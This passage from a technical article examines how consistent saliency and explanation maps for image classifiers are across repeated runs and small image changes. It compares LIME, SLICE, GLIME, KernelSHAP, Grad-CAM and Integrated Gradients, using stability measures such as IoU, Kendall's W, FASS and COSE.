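Two random lists would have an IoU of about 0.05, so even the lists in the last row overlap more than chance would produce. The overlap is still partial, since two lists of five superpixels have an IoU of 0.43 if they share three and 0.25 if they share two. The near-perfect match came from a network that classified only 35% of its images correctly. Even where the lists overlapped, the coefficients were quite different. The match also depended partly on giving both methods the same fill, whereas a typical user runs LIME with mean colours and Integrated Gradients with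 black.

LIME and Shapley values emphasize different altered copies of the image. LIME's coin tosses nearly always hide about half of the superpixels. With 100 superpixels, around 95% of copies show between 40 and 60 of them, and a copy that shows 90 or more will practically never occur. The Shapley formula instead gives the same total weight to every stage of assembling the image, from the first region revealed to the last. According to Rashid and colleagues, for *k* superpixels, the chance that LIME draws a copy with a given number shown, multiplied by the Shapley weight of one such copy, always equals 0.5*ᵏ*/(*k* + 1), so the more often LIME draws a kind of copy, the less each one would count in a Shapley value.

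LIME's sampling matters most when a classifier fails on half-hidden images. Rashid and colleagues used a photograph of a hyena that the network recognised with 99.46% confidence, but the altered copies LIME sampled hardly resembled it. As they increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200, the copies' scores bunched together, and LIME's coefficients became small and almost uniform.

To fix this, they draw a random probability between 0 and 1 for each copy and use it in place of the fair coin's 50%, so that every number of visible superpixels is equally likely. On 150 ImageNet photographs, with ten runs each, the scores then covered a much wider range and the coefficients varied more between superpixels. This doesn't prove that the coefficients are more accurate, since random error also makes them vary.

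The remedy also does not turn LIME into SHAP. To avoid biasing the fit, Rashid and colleagues multiply each copy's weight by (*k* + 1) × C(*k*, *i*) / 2*ᵏ*, where *i* is the number of superpixels shown. With 100 superpixels, this factor is about 8 for a copy that shows 50 and about 10⁻¹⁵ for one that shows 90. The sample includes nearly complete images, but they have almost no influence on the result, and the method still estimates LIME's coefficients. By contrast, with 100 regions, KernelSHAP gives all the copies that hide exactly one region about 25 times as much total weight as all those that hide 50.

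## Repeated runs on the same image

The easiest test of consistency is to run a method twice on the same image and network. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM have no random step, so they give the same result each time if the network is in evaluation mode. In training mode, many networks switch off units at random. A graphics processor may also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding of the last few digits but makes no visible difference to a heatmap.

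LIME and KernelSHAP fit the linear model to a different random set of altered copies on each run. If LIME draws only four of the eight possible copies in the three-region example, where the score is 0.6*A* + 0.3*ABC*, it has just enough to determine an offset and three coefficients.

| Regions shown in the copies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| none, AB, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
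| none, AB, BC, ABC | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| All eight, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

B's coefficient is 0.15, 0 or −0.3, depending on the small sample used, even though showing B never lowers the score. Showing B changes the score only when A and C are also visible, so its coefficient depends on which combinations are in the sample. Each model fitted to four copies reproduces those four scores perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the coefficients are reliable.

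Real runs use many more copies than coefficients, which makes such extremes rare. If the copies have similar weights, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2*s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of copies and *s* is the standard deviation of the variation the linear model doesn't explain. With 1,000 copies and an *s* of 0.2, the error is about 0.013. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.1 will stay near the top of the list, but two with coefficients of 0.020 and 0.025 will swap places in nearly two runs out of five. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

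Using more superpixels tends to make repeated runs less consistent, because each superpixel holds a smaller share of the evidence while the error stays about the same. The finely divided hyena photograph has nearly uniform coefficients, so even small errors can reorder them. Rashid and colleagues averaged ten runs for each published map to reduce the randomness.

LIME's explanations can also vary between runs on tabular data. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 LIME runs on one case from a table of breast cancer data, with 1,000 artificial data points per run. Only three features were consistently among the five that LIME selected. The paper proposes using a statistical test to determine how many points each explanation needs, instead of using a fixed number for all.

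### Copies with almost no weight

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, report some of the least consistent results for rerunning LIME on the same image. They took one image from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and explained ResNet18's top prediction for each image with ten random seeds, keeping the image's superpixels the same. For every pair of runs, they compared the 20 superpixels with the highest coefficients. The average IoU was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies of the image per run, and in one published example it was below 0.4 with 16,384 copies. Results for a small transformer were similar.

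An IoU of 0.4 means that two lists of 20 superpixels share 11 or 12. This overlap is worse if the image has fewer superpixels, because more of it could be due to chance. Two random lists of 20 would share about four superpixels if the image had 100, but about ten if it had only 40.

The main cause is the weighting of the copies. Tan and colleagues give each copy a weight of exp(−*h*/*σ*²), where *h* is the number of hidden superpixels and *σ*, the kernel width, is 0.25. Each additional hidden superpixel divides the weight by about nine million. With 20 superpixels, a typical copy hides ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only copies that hide at most one superpixel have enough weight to matter, and they make up about 1 in 50,000 possible copies. A run of 16,384 random copies would probably contain none of them. With 40 superpixels, the chance of drawing one in such a run is less than one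 in a million.

LIME's penalty on large coefficients, normally negligible, then outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The order of the coefficients depends on the few copies that happened to hide the fewest superpixels, and these copies change with every seed. LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues removed the weights, but removing only the penalty helped little.

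Drawing more copies of the image is a poor way to reduce the variation between runs. With unlimited copies, this version of LIME would rank each superpixel by how much the score drops when only that superpixel is removed. For an image with 40 superpixels, this ranking can be computed directly with 41 runs of the classifier, one on the full image and one with each superpixel removed.

Tan and colleagues instead build the weights into the sampling. Their GLIME-Binomial method draws copies close to the original more often and then counts all copies equally. At a width of 0.25, its top-20 IoU was 0.998 with 1,024 copies. But by their formula, the method hides each superpixel only about once in nine million draws at this width. With 40 superpixels, more than 99% of such runs would contain only the unaltered photograph, so they would agree because they had tested nothing. The 0.911 for GLIME-Gauss,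 which adds random noise to the image instead of hiding patches, is more meaningful.

### Changes of sign and changes of rank

Between runs, a superpixel can change rank or switch from counting as evidence for "cat" to counting against it. The switch is more serious than a small change in rank, such as from third to fourth, which is a minor nuisance. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) measured the two kinds of change separately. The study used 50 photographs of pets and 50 from PASCAL VOC, explained the predictions of two networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, and ran each method 20 times.

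They calculate the entropy of each coefficient's sign as −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the coefficient is positive. The entropy is 0 for a superpixel whose coefficient never changes sign, 1 for one whose coefficient is positive in half the runs, and about 0.29 for one whose coefficient is negative in one run out of 20.

Rank-biased overlap measures how similar the ranks are between two runs. It compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with rapidly shrinking weights. The chosen setting puts 80% of the weight on the top one, so two runs that only swap first and second place score just 0.2. The combined score is the rank similarity multiplied by one minus the average sign entropy.

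This measure is harsh because most images contain patches that have little or no effect on the classifier's score. Their coefficients are close to zero, so their signs are nearly random. If 35 of 50 superpixels are like this, the combined score cannot exceed about 0.3, even if the important patches stay the same in every run.

SLICE differs from LIME in two ways. The first change is to the list of superpixels:

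1. Make a set of altered copies and record the classifier's scores.
2. Refit the linear model to thousands of random resamples of this set.
3. Drop every superpixel whose coefficient changes sign between the refits.
4. Repeat, for up to ten rounds, until the remaining signs are stable.

The other change is to blur a superpixel slightly instead of blacking it out, with the strength of the blur chosen for each image and network so that the linear model fits well. The supplement to *SLICE* reports median gains over LIME of 0.60 to 0.76 in the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME did better on only one of the 200 combinations of image and network.

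Some of the gain was inevitable, since SLICE removes the superpixels that would have lowered its score. But the blur seems to matter more. The full method beat a version with only the removal step by a median of more than 0.5. It beat a version with only the blur by about 0.2 on InceptionV3 and by just 0.01 to 0.02 on ResNet50. A slight blur barely changes the photograph, so the classifier's scores vary little and a linear model can fit them closely. However, the coefficients then describe the effect of slightly blurring a patch, which may be quite different from the effect of removing it.

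Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the work and added a third set of photographs, MS COCO. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed the claim that it is also more faithful, because LIME's regions often overlapped better with the outline of the object. However, such overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The original evidence also had a weakness, because Bora and colleagues tested faithfulness by blurring superpixels, the same kind of change that SLICE uses to build its explanations.

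SLICE is also slow, taking 89 seconds per image on InceptionV3 compared with 19 for LIME. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a faster alternative, GRID-LIME, which replaces superpixels with a regular grid and was more stable than LIME.

### Why LIME did well in a later study

After these results, it is surprising how well ordinary LIME did in 2026. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran it ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with the superpixels held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which compares any number of rankings at once. If *m* runs rank *n* superpixels, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each superpixel's total rank and the average total, then

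*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Suppose two runs rank the regions A, B, C and a third ranks them A, C, B. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, their average is 6, and *S* is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. This gives *W* = 168/216, or 0.78. Identical rankings give 1, and ten random rankings give about 0.1 on average. *BayLIME* (2020), which used the same measure, points out that *W* ignores the size of the coefficients, so two runs with the same order but very different values count as identical.

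Lindl and colleagues compared LIME with two variants that use image-generating networks to fill the hidden regions with plausible content. They calculated *W* for the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, ignoring sign.

| Method | Fill for hidden regions | Mean *W* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour of the superpixel | 0.889 | 0.080 |
| LILI | Painted by the LaMa network | 0.852 | 0.109 |
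| LIME-G | Painted by the DeepFill network | 0.723 | 0.184 |

For ten runs, these values of *W* correspond to average pairwise Spearman correlations of about 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69. Lindl and colleagues suggest that the painted fills are less repeatable because the content of one hidden patch depends on which other patches are hidden. LIME, by contrast, always fills a given patch with the same colour.

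LIME's 0.889 looks incompatible with the results of Tan and colleagues, so it helps to compare the settings.

| Setting | Tan and colleagues | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Quickshift, fixed | Quickshift, fixed |
| Fill | Mean colour | Mean colour |
| Copies per run | Up to 16,384 | About 1,000 |
| Distance used for weights | Euclidean | LIME's default (cosine) |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 (default) |
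| Weight of a half-hidden copy | About 10⁻⁷⁰ for 20 superpixels | About 0.5 |
| Agreement measure | IoU of the top 20 | *W* for ten superpixels |

The number of copies can't explain the gap, because Tan and colleagues used more copies and got worse agreement. Fixed segmentation can't explain it either, because both studies used it. Both also used quickshift with its usual settings, so the number of superpixels probably didn't differ enough to matter.

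The choice of distance probably explains this. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, LIME uses the cosine distance for images by default, which runs from 0 to 1, so a width of 0.25 is reasonable. Tan and colleagues switched to the Euclidean distance, which reaches 6.3 for an image with 40 superpixels, but kept the width at 0.25. Their results are a good reason to be wary of that combination, but they are little evidence about LIME as most people run it.

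Other data from Tan and colleagues support this reading. At a width of 5, a typical copy of an image with 40 superpixels has a weight of about 0.45, close to the default in Lindl and colleagues' study. GLIME-Binomial at that width shows each superpixel with a probability of 0.51, so it is nearly the same as ordinary LIME. With 1,024 copies, its top-20 IoU was 0.66, which means two runs shared about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. That is far better than 0.4, but a user would still see several patches change between runs.

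The choice of measure explains some of the remaining difference. Kendall's *W* here covers only ten superpixels, selected after averaging all the runs. If another superpixel replaces one of them in the top ten in half of the runs, the IoU of the top ten falls, but *W* may not change. The choice of measure probably also lowered LIME's scores in the SLICE experiments, where Bora and colleagues counted sign changes in every superpixel, including the irrelevant ones. They also filled hidden patches with black, which made the classifier's scores vary more.

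### Segmentation

All of these comparisons leave out the variation from Quickshift's random step. Tan and colleagues fixed its seed so that every run would use the same superpixels. Someone who runs LIME twice without fixing the seed may get different superpixel outlines as well as different coefficients, and even a small shift in a boundary can halve a coefficient.

The choice of segmentation method also affects how much the coefficients vary when the outlines stay fixed. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues tested this in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), using scanned invoices, budgets and forms and a ResNet-50 trained to sort documents into 16 types. They compared quickshift and SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the coefficients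 from repeated runs.

| Regions | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.875 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 |

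The last five rows are the most useful because the text boxes stay the same while the rest of the page is divided into more and more regions. The correlation falls at each step, as expected if more coefficients have to be estimated from the same number of altered copies. Quickshift did worse than even the finest of these grids. Telnoff and colleagues also found that the regions designed for documents gave stable results with fewer altered copies.

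These figures don't apply directly to photographs. A scanned page is mostly blank, and the correlation gives the noisy order of its blank regions as much weight as the order of the other regions. The settings were also unusual, with black fill, a Euclidean distance, a width of 1 and no penalty on large coefficients.

Coarse regions make maps more repeatable, but they can hide what the classifier uses. A 4 × 4 grid has only 16 coefficients to estimate, and a single region covering the whole page would give perfect agreement between runs. Text boxes had a slightly lower correlation than the 4 × 4 grid but were more informative. They helped reveal that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a shortcut that LIME with superpixels often obscured.

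DSEG-LIME applies a similar idea to photographs. It replaces quickshift with a network trained to outline whole objects and lets the user choose how finely to divide them. Fewer, larger regions should again make repeated runs more alike, but a region that covers a whole dog cannot show whether the classifier relies on the dog's ear.

### KernelSHAP

The rerun evidence for KernelSHAP comes from tabular data, not images. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) gives an example from a dataset of dry bean measurements, in which the same bean was explained 20 times with 200 altered inputs each time. The score was 0.74, which is the number of features with non-zero values in all 20 explanations divided by the number with a non-zero value in at least one. This score is stricter than an average over pairs of runs, since a single deviant run lowers it.

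The variation comes from the combinations of features that the program draws at random. It starts with the combinations that have the most weight, those that hide or show exactly one feature, and includes them all if there are enough copies. It then moves on to those that hide or show exactly two, and so on, and draws at random once too few copies remain for a complete set. With 100 superpixels and 1,000 copies, the first 200 copies would be identical in every run. A complete second set would take another 9,900, so the other 800 copies would be random.

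KernelSHAP thus has a fixed core that LIME lacks, which should make its results more consistent between runs. But it also weights the copies differently, with an effect that depends on the classifier and the fill, so it is hard to predict whether its image maps are more repeatable than LIME's. The bean result doesn't settle this, because an image usually has many more superpixels than a bean has measurements.

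### Repeatable but wrong

Fixing LIME's random seed makes its maps identical across runs on the same image, but no more accurate. Rerunning a method with different seeds shows how much of a map is due to chance. A patch that changes sign from run to run is too unreliable to support an argument, though a stable patch may still reflect the same error in every run.

SHAP needs a set of background examples to stand in for missing features, and its results depend on how the user selects them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that when the examples were selected with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar examples, the results were very similar across runs. This similarity does not show that the results matched the reference values.

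Lindl and colleagues describe a photograph that InceptionV3 classified as "band-aid". LIME did not rank the superpixel containing the band-aid first with any of eight simple fills, including its default, although the gradient map suggested that this patch influenced the prediction. LIME tends to miss a patch when the fill resembles it or when the patch's outline alone is enough to identify the object. Using more altered copies of the image doesn't help because they all have the same flaw. LILI ranked the band-aid patch first, though it was slightly less repeatable than LIME across the 100 test photographs.

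## Small changes to the image

A method that gives the same map on every run may still give a very different one when the photograph is slightly noisier, darker or tilted. Researchers measure input stability by altering an image slightly, recomputing the map and comparing the two maps.

### Measuring how far a map moves

A map is a long list of numbers, so the distance between two maps is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Let *e*(*x*) be the map for image *x*, and let *x*′ be an altered image within a small radius of *x*. Three measures are common:

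- average sensitivity: the mean of ‖*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)‖ over many altered images
- maximum sensitivity: the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)‖
- local Lipschitz estimate: the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, which is the change in the map per unit of change in the image

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5, and the map gives them 0.6 and 0.2.

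| Altered image | Change in the image | New map | Change in the map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.54, 0.28 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.56, 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.51, 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.51, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.56, 0.23 | 0.05 | 5 |

The average sensitivity is 0.10, the maximum sensitivity is 0.15 and the Lipschitz estimate is 5. The Lipschitz estimate comes from the last image, even though its map changed least, because the image itself barely changed.

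Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer maximum sensitivity as a measure over the Lipschitz ratio, because the ratio can grow without limit for gradient maps. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the jump give a ratio of 1,000. They also point out that a constant map gets a perfect score, so a map that highlights the same disc in the middle of every picture would get one too.

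Multiplying a map by ten also makes all three measures ten times worse, although the heatmap looks the same. Relative input stability corrects for this by dividing the change in the map by the length of the original map, and the change in the image by the length of the original image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) applies several of these measures to 100 ImageNet photographs, with 50 random alterations of each. The table shows some of the results for ResNet101, a convolutional network. Lower values are better, and ERIG is the paper's own variant of Integrated Gradients.

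| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by maximum sensitivity, but less than a third as stable by the relative measure. ERIG is the most stable method by both measures, but its lead over the next best method is more than 100-fold by maximum sensitivity and about 12-fold by the relative measure. Much of the larger lead therefore comes from the tiny values in ERIG's maps.

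The Lipschitz column adds no information here. Random noise on 150,528 colour values has nearly the same length every time, about 22.4 in this experiment, so each entry is the maximum sensitivity divided by that length. Researchers have to search deliberately for an alteration with an unusually high ratio.

### The 2018 comparison

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) compared LIME, SHAP, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and three other methods on 100 images from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. For each image, an optimisation algorithm searched within a radius of 0.1 for the alteration with the highest Lipschitz ratio, using earlier results to choose what to try next. It was limited to 200 evaluations per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

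The search found small alterations that changed every method's maps considerably, with LIME's changing the most. A digit has 784 pixels, so even 200 evaluations explore very little of the space, and the true maximum is probably higher for every method. LIME's smaller search budget should have made it look more stable than it is, so the budget cannot explain its poor result. LIME's sampling noise can explain part of the result, because dividing that noise by a tiny change in the image makes it look large.

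For ImageNet photographs, the search was too slow to run on more than a few images. In the published example, a network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the alteration and 0.7307 after it. The two photographs look almost identical, but their gradient maps are very different. A single example can't establish how often this happens.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, are less stable than gradient methods. A year later, Yeh and colleagues found KernelSHAP more stable than two gradient methods. Its maximum sensitivity on MNIST was 0.35, compared with 0.47 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for gradients multiplied by the image. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.93, 1.08 and 1.15.

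Noise can shift the outlines of LIME's superpixels even if the classifier responds exactly as before, because the segmentation algorithm draws them from the image's colours. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) tested this on ten MNIST digits with increasing amounts of noise. When a person fixed the digit's outer edge by hand, the maps changed less under strong noise than with automatic outlines, but there was little difference under weak noise. Ten digits are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear, and reusing the original image's superpixels for the altered image would remove this effect from a comparison.

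People can also design alterations, too faint to see, that transform the map and leave the prediction unchanged.

### FASS

Most of these tests add noise, but photographs also differ in angle, framing, exposure and compression. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested such changes on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO. Their benchmark, FASS, covers Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer (ViT-B/16).

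1. Alter the image in one of five ways: rotate it by 15 degrees, shift it sideways by 20 pixels, make it 1.5 times as bright, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, or compress it as a JPEG of quality 40.
2. Discard the pair if the network's top label has changed.
3. Compute both maps and score their similarity in three ways.

The first score is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the maps in small windows of 11 by 11 pixels:

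*S* = (2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂))

Here *μ* is each map's average in the window, *σ*² is its variance, *σ*₁₂ is the covariance of the two maps, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The second score is Spearman's correlation *ρ* over all values, rescaled to *R* = (*ρ* + 1)/2. The third, *J*, is the IoU of the 100 highest values in each map. The FASS score is the average of the three, (*S* + *R* + *J*)/3.

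| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | *R*, ImageNet | *J*, ImageNet | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM came first in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. The *R* column rescales correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation. Converted back, the correlations on ImageNet are 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for LIME. A correlation of 0.16 is weak support for Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claim that LIME preserves the ranking of regions comparatively well even when their positions shift.

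For Integrated Gradients, a *J* of 0.060 means that the two maps share about 11 of their top 100 values. Grad-CAM's maps share about 48. *J* means little for LIME because all the pixels in a superpixel have the same coefficient. With about 100 superpixels per image, an average superpixel contains some 500 pixels, so which 100 values count as the "top" ones depends on how the software breaks ties.

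GradientSHAP scores slightly lower than Integrated Gradients, probably because of its random sampling. FASS gives both methods a black baseline, so GradientSHAP estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, but from random points along the path.

### Which pairs survived the check

The check on the label removed most of the pairs.

| Change | Average share of pairs kept | Range |
|---|---|---|
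| Rotation | 30.9% | 0.0–88.1% |
| Shift | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 0.0–9.0% |
| Noise | 34.5% | 0.0–94.4% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0.0–11.7% |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that, without the check, up to 99% of the pairs would contain maps for different predictions. That would be a serious flaw in any study that skips the check, but the figure is doubtful because shifting a photograph by 20 pixels or compressing it moderately doesn't usually change an ImageNet classifier's prediction.

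The reported figures also contradict each other. The average share kept on ImageNet is reported as 63.3%, but averaging the highest rates for the five changes gives only 41%. Every condition reportedly kept at least 553 pairs, but keeping 0.6% would leave only 240 even in the largest set, the 40,000 ImageNet images.

Two of the datasets are also a poor fit for the networks. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged tiny pictures sevenfold and kept the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For COCO, they gave each network a new final layer with 80 outputs and did no training on the dataset, so the predictions may be close to arbitrary and could therefore change easily. Only the ImageNet scores should be taken seriously, and even there the text gives Grad-CAM scores between 0.790 and 0.829 on individual networks, which cannot average 0.722.

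### Rotation and noise

FASS also compares kinds of change, averaged over all methods except LIME.

| Kind of change | SSIM | *R* | *J* | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (rotation, shift) | 0.725 | 0.666 | 0.099 | 0.497 |
| Colour and light (brightness, noise) | 0.770 | 0.724 | 0.178 | 0.557 |
| JPEG compression | 0.791 | 0.739 | 0.196 | 0.576 |

Geometric changes affected the maps most. However, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that this is mainly a comparison of rotation with noise, because almost no shifted pairs and few brightened pairs passed the check.

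A bigger problem is that FASS compares the maps without rotating them back. If the dog tilts by 15 degrees and the map tilts with it, the method has worked correctly but scores lower because the bright pixels have moved. At that angle, a point 80 pixels from the centre moves by about 21 pixels. The gap of 0.06 may therefore come entirely from maps that correctly rotated with the object.

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) undoes rotations, shifts and flips before comparing maps. On its measure, methods performed about equally well regardless of the size of the geometric change, but their performance varied with the size of changes in colour and light. This suggests that misalignment accounts for at least part of the FASS result.

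### When the map should move

A map gets a worse stability score when it changes, even if it changed because the classifier's behaviour did. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection to their own measure. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise and ask whether its explanation should include the noisy pixels. They say it probably should for debugging, because the engineer needs to know everything that influenced the output. For someone who wants to learn about the subject of the picture, they argue that the explanation should focus on stable evidence and may need to be even more stable than the classifier.

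Myana and colleagues make the distinction mathematically for ERIG. They split the change in a map into one part due to the change in the network's score along the path from the baseline, and another due to how the method redistributes that score among the pixels. A faithful method should show the first part. However, they prove only upper limits for the two parts, and these limits depend on properties of the network that are usually impossible to compute.

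The label check in FASS is a simpler but crude solution. A photograph whose "dog" probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 still passes if "dog" remains the top label, even though the classifier has lost much of its evidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a next step.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) redefine two images as similar if they differ by at most *ρ* and their scores for the predicted class, before conversion to probabilities, differ by at most *δ*. They then measure the average distance between the explanation maps of similar images. Plain noise is a poor way to produce such images. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed about half of the predictions, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85%. They therefore train a small image generator for each test image to produce variants with the same label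 and a similar score.

Kiourti and colleagues tried this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both networks, while an older sensitivity measure put Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one. They take the consistent ranking as a sign that their measure reflects the method and not the network. But the ranking could also be consistent because a method with small values will have small distances on any network. They also set a loose limit of *δ* = 5. A drop of 5 in one class's score cuts its odds against any other class about 150-fold if the other scores stay the same.

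SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in this study but the least faithful, as measured by how well the map predicted the effect of removing pixels. Yeh and colleagues, however, had found that moderate smoothing makes maps more stable and slightly more faithful. On ImageNet, smoothing reduced the gradient method's maximum sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 and its error in predicting score changes from 0.25 to 0.24. Sarpong and Commey offer a way to reconcile such results. Smoothing describes the classifier's average behaviour around an image, so it can improve measured faithfulness if the test also averages over that neighbourhood, but reduce it if the test concerns the image itself.

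### Rewarding maps that move at the right time

COSE tests stability and movement together. Its consistency score is the average SSIM of the two maps when the prediction stays the same. Its sensitivity score is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because of an altered image or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. The final score is the harmonic mean,

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

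which is high only if both parts are high. A map that never changes has a sensitivity of 0 and so a COSE of 0.

Daroya and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks and transformers on five datasets, and included the alterations in training so that the networks would be familiar with them. The table shows scores in per cent for ResNet50, with the overall averages in the last row. BlurIG is a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image instead of a black one.

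| Images | Grad-CAM | BlurIG | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 61.9 | 65.8 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.3 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 44.0 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 55.5 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.3 | 57.3 | 46.1 | 59.5 |
| Flower species (Oxford102) | 61.9 | 61.1 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| All networks and datasets | 64.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.1 |

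Grad-CAM still has the highest overall average, but it leads LIME by less than five points, whereas its FASS score on ImageNet was more than double LIME's. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM averages 58.5 across the five datasets, LIME 58.0 and BlurIG 60.7. All the methods did better on transformers than on convolutional networks.

The bird species lowered Grad-CAM's score. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to the method's broad patches, which hide small differences between maps. However, COSE assumes that the map should change whenever the label does, which isn't always true. If a classifier tells two kinds of sparrow apart by the breast, a faithful map may mark the breast for either one.

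SenC (sensitivity consistency) avoids that assumption by measuring whether the map and the prediction respond to the same parts of the image. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Hanxiao Tan divides each image into superpixels and hides random selections of them 5,000 times. Each superpixel then gets one number for how strongly hiding it affects the predicted probability and another for how strongly hiding it affects the map. SenC is Spearman's correlation between the two sets of numbers. In the dog photograph, hiding the head should change both the predicted probability and the map a lot, while hiding an irrelevant patch of sky should change neither.

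Random maps score about 0. On 1,000 MNIST digits, most methods scored above 0.6, but Grad-CAM did worse and varied more. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, Grad-CAM scored 0.052, hardly better than random, while DeepLift, which DeepSHAP builds on, scored 0.351. On ImageNet photographs with a transformer, Grad-CAM was among the best methods. SenC hides whole patches, a much larger change than a little noise, and may produce images unlike those the network was trained on. Tan left out LIME and similar methods because they would have taken too long.

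### Why Grad-CAM comes out ahead

A coarse grid makes a map stable almost regardless of what it shows. If noise moves the bright dot in a gradient map to the neighbouring pixel, the old and new dots don't overlap at full resolution. But if both maps are averaged over squares of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of one Grad-CAM cell in many networks, they are identical unless the dot crosses a boundary between squares. If the noise in a map were independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over the 1,024 pixels of a cell would reduce it to about 3% of its original size. Even the rotation in FASS moves much of the picture by less than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves suggest that the 7 by 7 grid absorbs small disturbances before they can affect the ranking of pixels.

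The other studies fit this explanation. Grad-CAM's lead is largest in FASS, which rewards maps that stay the same, and much smaller in COSE, which also requires maps to change. Its near-random SenC score was measured on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide. At that size, the last layer of a ResNet18 typically has a grid of at most 4 by 4 cells, which is hardly enough to distinguish 20 superpixels.

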